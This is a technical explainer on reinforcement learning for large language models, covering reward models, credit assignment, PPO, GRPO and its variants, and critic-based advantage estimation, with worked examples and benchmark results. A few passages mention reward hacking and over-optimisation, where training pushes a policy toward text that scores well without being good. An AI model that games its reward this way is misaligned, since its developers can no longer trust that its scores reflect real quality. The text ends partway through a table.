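# Reward models and credit assignment in reinforcement learning for large language models

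## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. When the system is a large language model, the actions are pieces of text. The model writes responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more probable. Developers usually do this after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and to imitate example answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train InstructGPT to follow instructions the way people prefer, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). DeepSeek used it to improve a model's mathematics and programming, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

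The score is hard to get right. When no program can check an answer, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to rate responses. Even a correct score doesn't show how much each part of a response contributed to the result. Working this out is called the credit assignment problem.

### The training loop

In each round, the trainer takes a batch of prompts and has the current model, called the policy, write one or more responses to each. Each response gets a numerical score, which the algorithm uses to calculate an advantage for each token (a word or a fragment of one). The advantage is a signed estimate of whether the token was better or worse than the policy's average choice at that point. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with negative advantage. The loop then repeats with the updated policy, often thousands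 of times. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) points out that all the algorithms in this field share this loop. They differ mainly in how they estimate the advantages and how they keep the update stable.

To apply reinforcement learning to a language model, researchers treat writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus every token so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, with weights $\theta$, is the language model itself, which already outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Choosing a token adds it to the text, so the next state is certain unless the model is also using outside tools. The reward $R$ is usually an outcome reward, which arrives once, after the last token.

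A single reward has to guide all the decisions in a response, and there can be a great many. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives a length of about 500 tokens for an easy school problem and an average of about 23,000 for DeepSeek-R1 on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Agents that use tools over dozens of turns routinely exceed 100,000 tokens.

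Some researchers describe the whole response as a single action. OpenAI's team described InstructGPT's training this way, with each episode consisting of one prompt and one response. On this view, there is no credit to divide within a response. Methods that give every token the same advantage effectively adopt this view.

### Where the score comes from

A verifier is a program that checks a result. For mathematics, DeepSeek's researchers told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, and compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, they used a compiler and test cases. They did not use neural reward models to score either the end of a response or its steps in reasoning tasks, because they had seen reward hacking with such models. In reward hacking, training pushes the policy towards text that scores well without being good.

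Most requests have no reference answer to match, though. For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek used rules wherever they could validate an answer, and a trained reward model for free-form answers and creative writing (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). The report describes rule-based checking as resistant to manipulation. That is fair in comparison with a reward model, but it is not guaranteed, because an answer matcher gives full marks to a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning.

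To test how accurately reward models predict human preferences, OpenAI's team divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the preferences of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted which response a new labeller would prefer 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose judgements were in the training data. The labellers agreed with one another only 73 to 77% of the time, so part of the models' error comes from human disagreement, which more training on the same kind of data will not remove.

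### The policy gradient

The aim is to maximise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]$, over prompts $x$ and responses $y$ from the policy. Differentiating this looks awkward, because the weights affect which responses appear, while the reward may come from a compiler that has no derivative. The way round is an identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The log-probability of a response is also the sum of the log-probabilities of its $T$ tokens. Together these give the policy gradient:

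$$
g = \nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]
$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely, and $R$ scales the update in that direction. Because the whole expression is an expectation, a trainer can estimate it by sampling responses and averaging.

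In this raw form the estimate is very noisy. If rewards are 0 or 1, every token in a successful response gets the same upward push and a failed response contributes nothing. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, set out several quantities that can replace $R$ without changing the expected gradient, and singled out the advantage as having almost the lowest possible variance. It rests on two expectations:

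$$
V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t], \qquad A(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)
$$

The value $V$ is the average reward the policy would get from a given point onward. $Q$ is the same average once the next token is fixed, and the advantage is $A = Q - V$. In plain text generation with a single reward at the end, the next token determines the next state, so $Q(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1})$ and a token's advantage is the change in value from before it to after it. After the last token, the actual reward takes the place of the value. Nobody knows the true values of a real policy, so most of the methods in dispute either estimate them or do without them.

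The simplest estimate of the advantage is $R - b(s_t)$, where $b$ is a baseline, an expected reward that the trainer subtracts from the actual one. With a sensible baseline, failures push probabilities down as well as successes pushing them up. Subtracting it does not change the expected gradient, provided that $b$ does not depend on the current action:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] &= b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \\
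&= b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0
\end{aligned}
$$

The probabilities of all possible tokens always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. An inaccurate baseline $b$ therefore makes the gradient noisier but leaves its average correct. Venkatraman and colleagues use the same argument to justify baselines built on information hidden from the policy, such as a reference answer or the other responses to the same prompt. The baseline can't use later tokens of the same response, because they depend on the current one.

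### Bias, clipping and drift

A gradient estimate can be wrong because of variance, meaning it changes from batch to batch, or because of bias, meaning that even its average over infinitely many batches is wrong. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected squared error for a batch of $B$ responses as $\|\text{bias}\|^2 + \text{variance}/B$. Doubling the batch halves the second term but doesn't change the first. Schulman and his co-authors (2015) called bias "more pernicious" because a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data. In practice, however, data is limited, and accepting a little bias may be worthwhile if it greatly reduces variance.

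Bootstrapping, in which a critic (a network trained to predict value) uses its own later predictions in place of the observed reward, is a common source of bias for language models. A critic used only as a baseline adds no bias. Long responses can increase the variance. For rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues derive an upper limit on the variance that grows in proportion to the number of actions, though the variance itself may grow more slowly.

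Sampling text is expensive, so trainers often take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses, and further steps can wreck it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, tracks the mismatch with the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$ and maximises

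$$
\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]
$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a token with positive advantage, the incentive to raise its probability ends once the ratio passes 1.2. For one with negative advantage, the incentive to lower it ends below 0.8. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, clipping averaged 0.82 and the same objective without it averaged −0.39, a negative figure that came from a disastrous result on one task.

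Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability ratio past the limit, but updates to other tokens can still carry it past. So the policy can change by more than the 20% per update that Roitman (2026) gives as the maximum in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The limit also allows rare tokens much smaller changes in probability. A token with probability 0.001 reaches it at 0.0012, while one with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, used PPO to train a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, and its reward rose and then collapsed. Training was stable when they limited the change in probability instead of the ratio, but became unstable when they also let the critic's predictions replace more of the observed reward. A collapse under PPO is therefore weak evidence against critics unless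 the experimenter has ruled out the clipping rule as the cause.

Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started. To limit this drift, the trainer usually adds a penalty for diverging from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The trainer then maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions differ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the trainer applies the reward-model score at the end of the response and a penalty at each token. The penalty is about $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A token four times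 as likely under the policy as under the reference receives a penalty of about $1.4\beta$.

OpenAI's team added this penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which further training raises an imperfect score while real quality falls. The case for the penalty is weaker with verifiers, and many reasoning projects now switch it off, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples. The choice has been based more on habit than on measurement, and as late as December 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators* noted a lack of experiments on how different forms of the penalty affect final performance.

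### Three sources of error

Sampling more responses does not correct errors in how the reward model scores them. If a reward model scores confident prose above correct prose, a larger batch only makes the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise.

A correct score may not show which tokens were responsible for it. Suppose a long solution fails because of an error in one line. An outcome reward then lowers the probability of every line, including the sound ones. Over enough samples, the increases and decreases in a harmless line's probability cancel, because the line makes success neither more nor less likely. Uniform credit is therefore noisy rather than biased, and the practical question is whether finer credit removes the noise with less compute than extra sampling would.

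Judging a prompt on few samples also adds noise. If a policy solves a problem half the time, then on average one in eight sets of four attempts will be all right or all wrong, making the problem look trivial or hopeless. Rewards of 0 or 1 add more noise than closely clustered scores would.

### An example and the main positions

In an invented example, a policy solves a mathematics problem with probability 0.5. The trainer samples four responses, which earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. One failed response has three steps. The chance of success is 0.6 after the first step, 0.2 after the second and 0 after the third. In real training, the trainer would have only the four rewards and would have to estimate or ignore the chances of success after each step.

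Group-comparison methods such as GRPO use the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that this cancels out the prompt's difficulty without anyone having to predict it. Qi and colleagues, among others, argue that a carefully trained critic can match this with one response per prompt and give each token its own advantage. After more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues concluded that neither approach is always better, and that the choice depends on batch size, reliance on the critic and the complexity of the task. Some researchers want to assign credit within a response but distrust a critic's predictions, so they re-run the policy from intermediate points and count how often it succeeds. Others avoid the extra runs by using a rule to spread the single score over the tokens. Supporters of process reward models prefer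 to score each reasoning step directly, so that a sound step in a failed response need not be penalised. Researchers working on better reward models think the score itself matters most where no verifier exists, because assigning credit precisely from a wrong score only teaches the wrong behaviour faster.

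## Comparing whole responses to the same prompt

A correct answer is more informative when the policy rarely solves the problem than when it always does. Group-comparison methods account for this difference without a critic, but in their standard form they give every token in a response the same advantage.

### The case for dropping the critic

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Back to Basics* that PPO can require four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic, which is usually another copy of the language model. A trainer who drops the critic, replaces the reward model with a verifier and switches off the KL penalty needs only the policy. In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-parameter models to use software tools, running PPO on 16 GPUs and GRPO on 8, with similar times per training step.

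A critic's predictions can also be wrong. The critic has to predict the final reward from every token, but it learns from a single score at the end of the response. It often starts as a copy of a reward model, which was not trained to predict how this policy would finish a partial answer. The policy is already competent when this training starts, and Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) argue in *GRPO-λ* that the critic therefore has to catch up with it.

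Ahmadian and colleagues tested the effect of relying on a critic by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preference data with different values of λ, a setting that controls bootstrapping. At λ = 1 the advantage uses the actual final reward, and at λ = 0 it uses the critic's prediction one token later. The reward got steadily worse as λ fell. They attribute this to the pretrained model putting most of its probability on a few tokens at each point, which keeps variance low, so accepting bias to reduce it further helps little. This is better evidence against bootstrapping than against critics, because the best run, at λ = 1, still subtracted a learned baseline at each token.

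In the same study, the simplest policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons that its responses won. RLOO, a group-comparison method, beat PPO on every dataset and model tested. The tasks were chat and summarisation, where responses are short. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO and used it to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. DeepSeek later used GRPO with verifiers to train DeepSeek-R1. So one verified reward per response is enough for large gains, though only a direct trial can show whether a good critic would have done better.

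Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical reason why these methods work on long responses in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs*. During an update, gradients flow back from later tokens to the model's internal state at earlier ones through attention, which lets each token draw on those before it. The paper proves that, in an idealised setting where actions vary smoothly, this backward signal equals the gradient of the value on average. With real tokens, the signal omits the effect of sampling one token instead of another, but the paper's upper bound on the resulting error shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. The signal still carries the advantage the trainer assigned, even if a sound step was given a negative one.

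### The formulas

REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method. Treating the whole response $y$ as one action, its update with a baseline is

$$
(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)
$$

A simple choice for $b$ is the average of all rewards so far in training. That average is the same for every prompt, so a success on an easy problem earns as much credit as a success on a hard one. Group methods sample $K$ responses to each prompt and build a separate baseline from their rewards. With group mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the advantages of response $i$ are

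$$
A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad
A_i^{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = R_i - \bar R, \qquad
A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma}
$$

RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out, because each response's baseline leaves out its own reward. GRPO and Dr. GRPO include it, which technically breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the current action. The damage is only a change of scale. If $b_i$ is the leave-one-out baseline, the group's rewards add up to $R_i + (K-1)b_i$, so

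$$
R_i - \bar R = R_i - \frac{R_i + (K-1)b_i}{K} = \frac{K-1}{K}\,(R_i - b_i)
$$

The factor $(K-1)/K$ is the same for every response, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) use this identity to argue that the only substantive difference between GRPO and RLOO is the division by $\sigma$.

In the running example, the four responses earned 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the population standard deviation are both 0.5.

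| Method | Baseline | Each successful response | Each failed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GRPO | 0.5, then divide by 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| RLOO | average of the other three | +0.67 | −0.67 |

Every token in a response gets the value in that response's row. The three steps of the failed response changed its chance of success by +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, which are their true advantages. All three methods make the first step less likely, even though it raised the chance of success.

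GRPO also divides each response's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, shows that this favours long wrong answers over short ones. With an advantage of −1, each token of a 1,000-token failure carries a penalty of 0.001, while each token of a 10,000-token failure carries a penalty of 0.0001. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward's growth had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this lengthening and made incorrect answers much shorter. Longer responses during training are therefore weak evidence that a model is learning to reason more carefully. All five open-source PPO implementations that the study examined also divided by length, although PPO's published formula does not.

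### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Suppose that $k$ of the $K$ responses are correct and that rewards are 0 or 1. Then $\sigma = \sqrt{k(K-k)}/K$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses, and $\bar s_-$ the average over incorrect ones. Bay and Yearick show that, before any clipping or KL penalty, the updates for one prompt are exactly

$$
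g_{\text{GRPO}} = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-)
$$

With or without the division, the update moves the policy from incorrect responses towards correct ones and is largest for an even split. The division makes the update shrink more slowly as the split becomes more uneven. *What Broke & Why* warns that GRPO gives nearly decided prompts larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the responses in the minority. In a group of eight with seven successes, the single failure gets −2.65, compared with −1 in an even split, while each success gets only +0.38. If the difference between correct and incorrect responses is equally large in both groups, the uneven group's total update is 66% as large as the even group's. Without the division, it would be 44% as large.

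With large groups, the division changes the training objective. Dr. GRPO maximises the average success rate $p$, while GRPO maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The slope of that function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 for a problem solved half the time and about 4.6 for one solved 5% or 95% of the time. Under GRPO, a small gain on a problem at either extreme therefore counts more than twice as much as the same gain on a problem solved half the time. The extra weight may be useful on hard problems, but there seems to be little reason for it on problems that the policy already solves 95% of the time.

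Bay and Yearick estimated the size of the effect on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with success rates from 64 attempts each by a Llama model. With very large groups, the division would raise the share of the update that comes from problems solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%, because all eight responses to such a problem often get the same reward. In the same simulation, GRPO reached a 99% success rate on the hardest quarter of problems, and Dr. GRPO reached 88%. Each simulated problem had its own single adjustable number, so learning on one could not affect another. Part of the gap may be due to step size, since Dr. GRPO's steps are at most half as long as GRPO's before any adjustment of the learning rate.

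Hu and colleagues object to the division on theoretical grounds. They use a framework called mirror learning, which guarantees that no update makes the policy worse if the update rule amounts to maximising the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The penalty must never be negative. When they rewrite a clipped update with scaled advantages in this form, the implied penalty for an unclipped action includes the term

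$$
\rho A\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)
$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of new to old probability. For positive advantages, this is non-negative only if $\sigma \ge 1$, and for negative ones only if $\sigma \le 1$. The guarantee therefore requires $\sigma = 1$ for every prompt, and with rewards of 0 or 1 the standard deviation never exceeds 0.5.

The proof rules out one way to obtain a guarantee, but it does not show that training gets worse. If a policy could adjust its answers to each prompt separately, dividing one prompt's objective by a positive number would not change the best update for that prompt. A language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update can worsen its answers to one prompt to improve its answers to another whose objective the division has scaled up.

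*REINFORCE++* (2025) avoids this by scaling by the standard deviation of the whole batch. With around a thousand responses in a batch, the standard deviation hardly varies between batches, so dividing by it acts like a fixed change to the learning rate and doesn't change the relative weight of prompts. Hu and colleagues prove that batch scaling preserves their guarantee, and they use it in their method, SeeUPO, which trains agents that work over several turns. SeeUPO updates the turns one at a time from last to first, so that each update takes account of changes already made to later turns.

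Using the Qwen3-14B model, SeeUPO averaged 60.8% on two tool-use benchmarks, compared with 42.4% for GRPO, but each SeeUPO training step took about one and a half times as long. Updating from first to last instead of in reverse lowered SeeUPO's average to 55.2%, and a random order lowered it to 42.3%. Hu and colleagues also kept the reverse order and varied only how the advantages were scaled. Batch scaling scored 60.8%, group scaling 60.3% and no scaling 47.1%. Of these three, only group scaling breaks the guarantee, yet it scored almost as well as batch scaling and far better than no scaling.

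Their paper also identifies a problem with combining a group baseline and PPO's clipping. The group mean estimates the value at the prompt, but the value may be very different by the middle of a response. In their example, the value is 0 at the start and 10 at a later point, where a bad action has a true advantage of −5 but an advantage of +5 when measured against the starting value. A plain policy gradient is still correct on average with an inaccurate baseline, but PPO's clipping limit depends on the sign of the advantage, so it would let the bad action's probability rise by 20% when it should fall. The problem disappears if the trainer takes only one gradient step per batch, because the probability ratio is then still 1 and clipping has no effect.

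### Groups that teach nothing and groups that wait

When every response in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. For a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$, a group of $K$ responses has this outcome with probability $p^K + (1-p)^K$. With groups of eight, that is under 1% for a problem solved half the time and 66% for one solved 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick put the share of uninformative groups across Big-Math at 44% for groups of eight and 17% for groups of 64. About 11% of the problems were solved in all 64 attempts or in none, so larger groups would help little with these.

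DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups and samples other prompts until the batch is full. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, this was the fastest method per update, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples. Hard problems need larger groups for a reliable signal. On a problem solved half the time, a group of 11 responses gives 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a problem solved 5% of the time needs 69 responses to reach the same level. A fixed group size therefore uses either more samples than necessary on problems of medium difficulty or too few on hard ones.

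Larger groups also take longer to finish. The trainer can't calculate the group's mean until the last response is complete, so one very long response delays all the others, as Venkatraman and colleagues note. If 5% of responses run very long, a group of eight has a 34% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance. Some systems keep updating the policy while they wait. By the time the group is complete, its early responses may come from a policy several updates old, which makes the gradient less accurate.

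### Varying the advantage within a response

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, keep the group but replace its plain average with a weighted one. Some responses add more noise to the update than others, because unlikely tokens have large gradients and confident ones have small gradients. To reduce the noise, the baseline should fit the responses with large gradients most closely. For each position $t$, they choose the baseline $B_t$ that minimises the expected value of $W_t(R - B_t)^2$, where $W_t$ is the sum of squared gradient norms over the response's tokens so far. Setting the derivative to zero and estimating from the group gives

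$$
B_t = \frac{\sum_i W_t^{(i)} R_i}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}
$$

Calculating $W_t$ exactly would take a separate backward pass for every token. The paper's cheap substitute adds up the following quantity, which needs only the probabilities that the model has already produced:

$$
\hat w_t = 1 - 2\,\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)^2
$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, choosing the likely one adds 0.0002 and choosing the unlikely one adds 1.96. Suppose that by some position in the running example, each failed response has built up three times the weight of each successful one. The baseline at that position falls from 0.5 to 0.25, so tokens there get −0.25 in failed responses and +0.75 in successful ones.

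Li and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics with groups of 16 responses. On the 2025 AIME, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 30.3% with their baseline, 25.3% with GRPO and 24.4% with RLOO. A 7-billion-parameter model that could run Python code scored 28.1% with their baseline, 18.5% with GRPO and 26.7% with SimpleTIR, a method that filters out invalid attempts. These are each run's best scores during training, so they don't reflect the later collapse of several of the other methods. With the new baseline, groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 and used 66% fewer tokens, or 68% fewer when the model could run code. Both group sizes used the new baseline, so this doesn't show that four responses with it match 32 with GRPO.

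As in GRPO, each response's own reward is part of its baseline. Here, however, the reward's share of the baseline depends on the response's own weight, so the distortion this causes is no longer a constant factor that the learning rate can absorb. Li and colleagues call the resulting bias negligible and show that it shrinks in proportion to the group size, so it is largest in the groups of four that make the method attractive.

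The paper overstates what the method does by describing it as precise credit assignment. The gains come from less noise. The baseline at position 100 is the same for every response in the group, regardless of the text there. With rewards of 0 or 1, the baseline is always between 0 and 1, so no token in a failed response can get a positive advantage. The sound first step in the running example therefore still loses probability, though perhaps less.

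Parthasarathi and colleagues take a different approach in GRPO-λ. PPO normally builds a token's advantage by adding up later changes in the critic's predictions, with less weight on more distant ones. GRPO-λ keeps this weighted sum but has no critic, so it uses the response's whole group advantage $A_i$ in place of each change. Before clipping, the token at position $t$ in a response of $T$ tokens then has an effective advantage of

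$$
A_i\left(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{T-t}\right)
$$

With λ = 0, the method is ordinary GRPO. With λ = 0.99, which worked best, early tokens in a long response get almost 100 times the weight of the last token. To keep training stable, the method also allows no advantage below −0.1, so failures count for much less than successes.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO-λ averaged 45.1% accuracy across five mathematics benchmarks and several training sets, compared with 42.9% with GRPO. Average accuracy rose from 14.2% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model, and by 1.2 and 2.8 points for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. It is unclear how much of this comes from better credit assignment, because GRPO-λ also limits negative advantages, which could help by itself. Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried several other weightings, including one that emphasises both early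 and late tokens, and all of them beat GRPO in training. Such different weightings should not all have worked if the gains depended on putting credit in the right place. The policy also drifted further from the reference model than under GRPO, and the experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 7 billion parameters.

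## Learning a value for every token

With a critic's prediction as the baseline, calculating an advantage takes only one response per prompt rather than a group, so the same number of samples covers more prompts. The prediction also changes as the text develops, so tokens in the same response can get different advantages.

Training on one response per prompt doesn't require a critic. *SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running tally of successes and failures on each prompt and uses the success rate as the baseline. This accounts for a prompt's difficulty, but it works only if training repeats the prompts. It also gives every token in a response the same advantage, whereas a critic can assign different credit to different tokens.

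### Generalised advantage estimation

Let $V$ be the critic's prediction. When the only reward comes at the end, the one-step residual at token $t$ is

$$
\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \quad (t < T), \qquad \delta_T = R - V(s_T)
$$

It measures how far the prediction moved when the policy wrote that token. If the critic is exact, the residual is the token's true advantage. If it isn't, the trainer can look further ahead before relying on it. Adding up $k$ successive residuals cancels the predictions in between:

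$$
\hat A_t^{(k)} = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1} = V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t)
$$

Once the sum reaches the end of the response, the actual reward $R$ replaces $V(s_{t+k})$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman and colleagues analysed for simulated robots, averages these estimates, with each one weighted λ times as much as the one before:

$$
\hat A_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k \ge 1} \lambda^{k-1}\,\hat A_t^{(k)} = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l}
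$$

The second equality holds because $\delta_{t+l}$ appears in every estimate that looks more than $l$ steps ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. The original formula also discounts later rewards, but people training language models usually omit the discount.

In the running example, the failed response's chance of success went from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.2 and 0. An exact critic gives residuals of +0.1, −0.4 and −0.2, and GAE turns them into these advantages:

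| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | +0.1 | −0.15 | −0.5 |
| Step 2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Step 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

At λ = 0.5, the first step gets 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.15. At λ = 1, the residuals add up to $R - V(s_t)$, so the first step gets −0.5, the same as under Dr. GRPO. This estimate is still correct on average. The policy succeeds six times in ten from the end of the first step, so the step gets +0.5 with probability 0.6 and −0.5 with probability 0.4, which averages +0.1. But when each sample is either +0.5 or −0.5, it takes many samples to estimate an average of 0.1 accurately. With an exact critic, λ = 0 gives +0.1 from a single response.

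When rewards are 0 or 1 and predictions fall in the same range, a token in a failed response can never have a positive advantage at λ = 1, and the critic only changes how negative the advantage is. In this example, the sound first step gains probability only if λ is below about 0.22. Most language-model trainers set λ at or very near 1, so the token-level credit from a critic mainly reduces noise.

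When λ is low, errors in the critic's predictions can distort the advantages. Suppose the critic predicts 0.7 after the second step, where the true chance of success is 0.2. At λ = 0, the damaging second step now gets an advantage of +0.1 and the third gets −0.7. The second step gets the same +0.1 in every response that passes through this point, whatever the final reward, so sampling more responses only reinforces the mistake. At λ = 1, the second step still gets −0.6. The third step's advantage changes to −0.7, but the prediction is only a baseline for that step, and its error averages out. Schulman and colleagues showed that λ = 1 gives the correct gradient on average with any critic, while a lower λ adds bias unless the critic is accurate.

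### Why critics failed on long reasoning

Researchers training models on human preferences usually started the critic as a copy of the reward model and set λ to 0.95. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used this setup to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. The responses quickly became much shorter, and the model scored only 5.6% on the AIME.

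The verifier's score did not depend on length, so they looked at the advantages and found that earlier tokens had higher ones. They traced this to the reward model, which had been trained to score complete responses and gave lower scores to less complete text. When it was used as a critic, its predictions rose as the response got longer, which made the residuals positive for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. GAE adds up the residuals that follow each token, so earlier tokens, which have more residuals after them, got higher advantages.

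Setting λ below 1 caused a separate problem. In standard PPO, the critic learns to predict its own old prediction plus the GAE advantage. When λ is below 1, this target mixes the critic's later predictions with the final reward, which has a weight of $\lambda^{T-t}$ at token $t$. With λ = 0.95, that weight is only 0.006 for a token 100 tokens from the end, so over most of a long response the critic was trained almost entirely on its own predictions, including their errors.

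Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, fixes both faults. Before reinforcement learning starts, the trainer freezes the policy, samples responses from it and trains the critic to predict their actual rewards. The critic's loss drops fast at first, as its predictions move into the right range, and then slowly, which Yuan and colleagues interpret as the critic learning which tokens help. Pretraining the critic for too long can lower the policy's score. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy scored 20.6% on the AIME with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

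During reinforcement learning, VC-PPO uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so the critic always learns from the observed reward, and a lower λ for the policy's advantages to reduce noise. With responses of up to 8,000 tokens, the model scored 34.3% with the policy's λ at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1, compared with 35.8% for GRPO. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%, although their scores were almost the same on science questions and programming.

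These results reverse those of Ahmadian and colleagues, who found λ = 1 best for short chat responses. A plausible reason is that long responses have more noise to remove, and a pretrained critic does less harm in removing it. Yuan and colleagues also argue that training the critic and the policy with different values of λ adds no bias to the policy gradient. Their derivation shows this only for the prediction used as the baseline. The later predictions used in place of the reward still bias the gradient if they are wrong.

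Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, adjusted λ to the length of each response. The GAE weights $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$. Setting this sum in proportion to the length $L$ gives

$$
\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha L \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha L}
$$

With their choice of α = 0.05, λ is 0.98 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. At the first token, the final reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha} = e^{-20}$, or two billionths, regardless of length. The method carries a substantial share of the final reward directly back over only about the last 5% of the tokens. For earlier tokens, the advantages depend almost entirely on the critic's predictions. The policy could hardly have learned as well as it did if those predictions had been poor.

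VAPO scored 60% on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, compared with 50% for DAPO and 5% for plain PPO. Three repeated runs reached 60 to 61%. Yue and colleagues then removed each of its seven changes in turn:

| Change removed | Score on the 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
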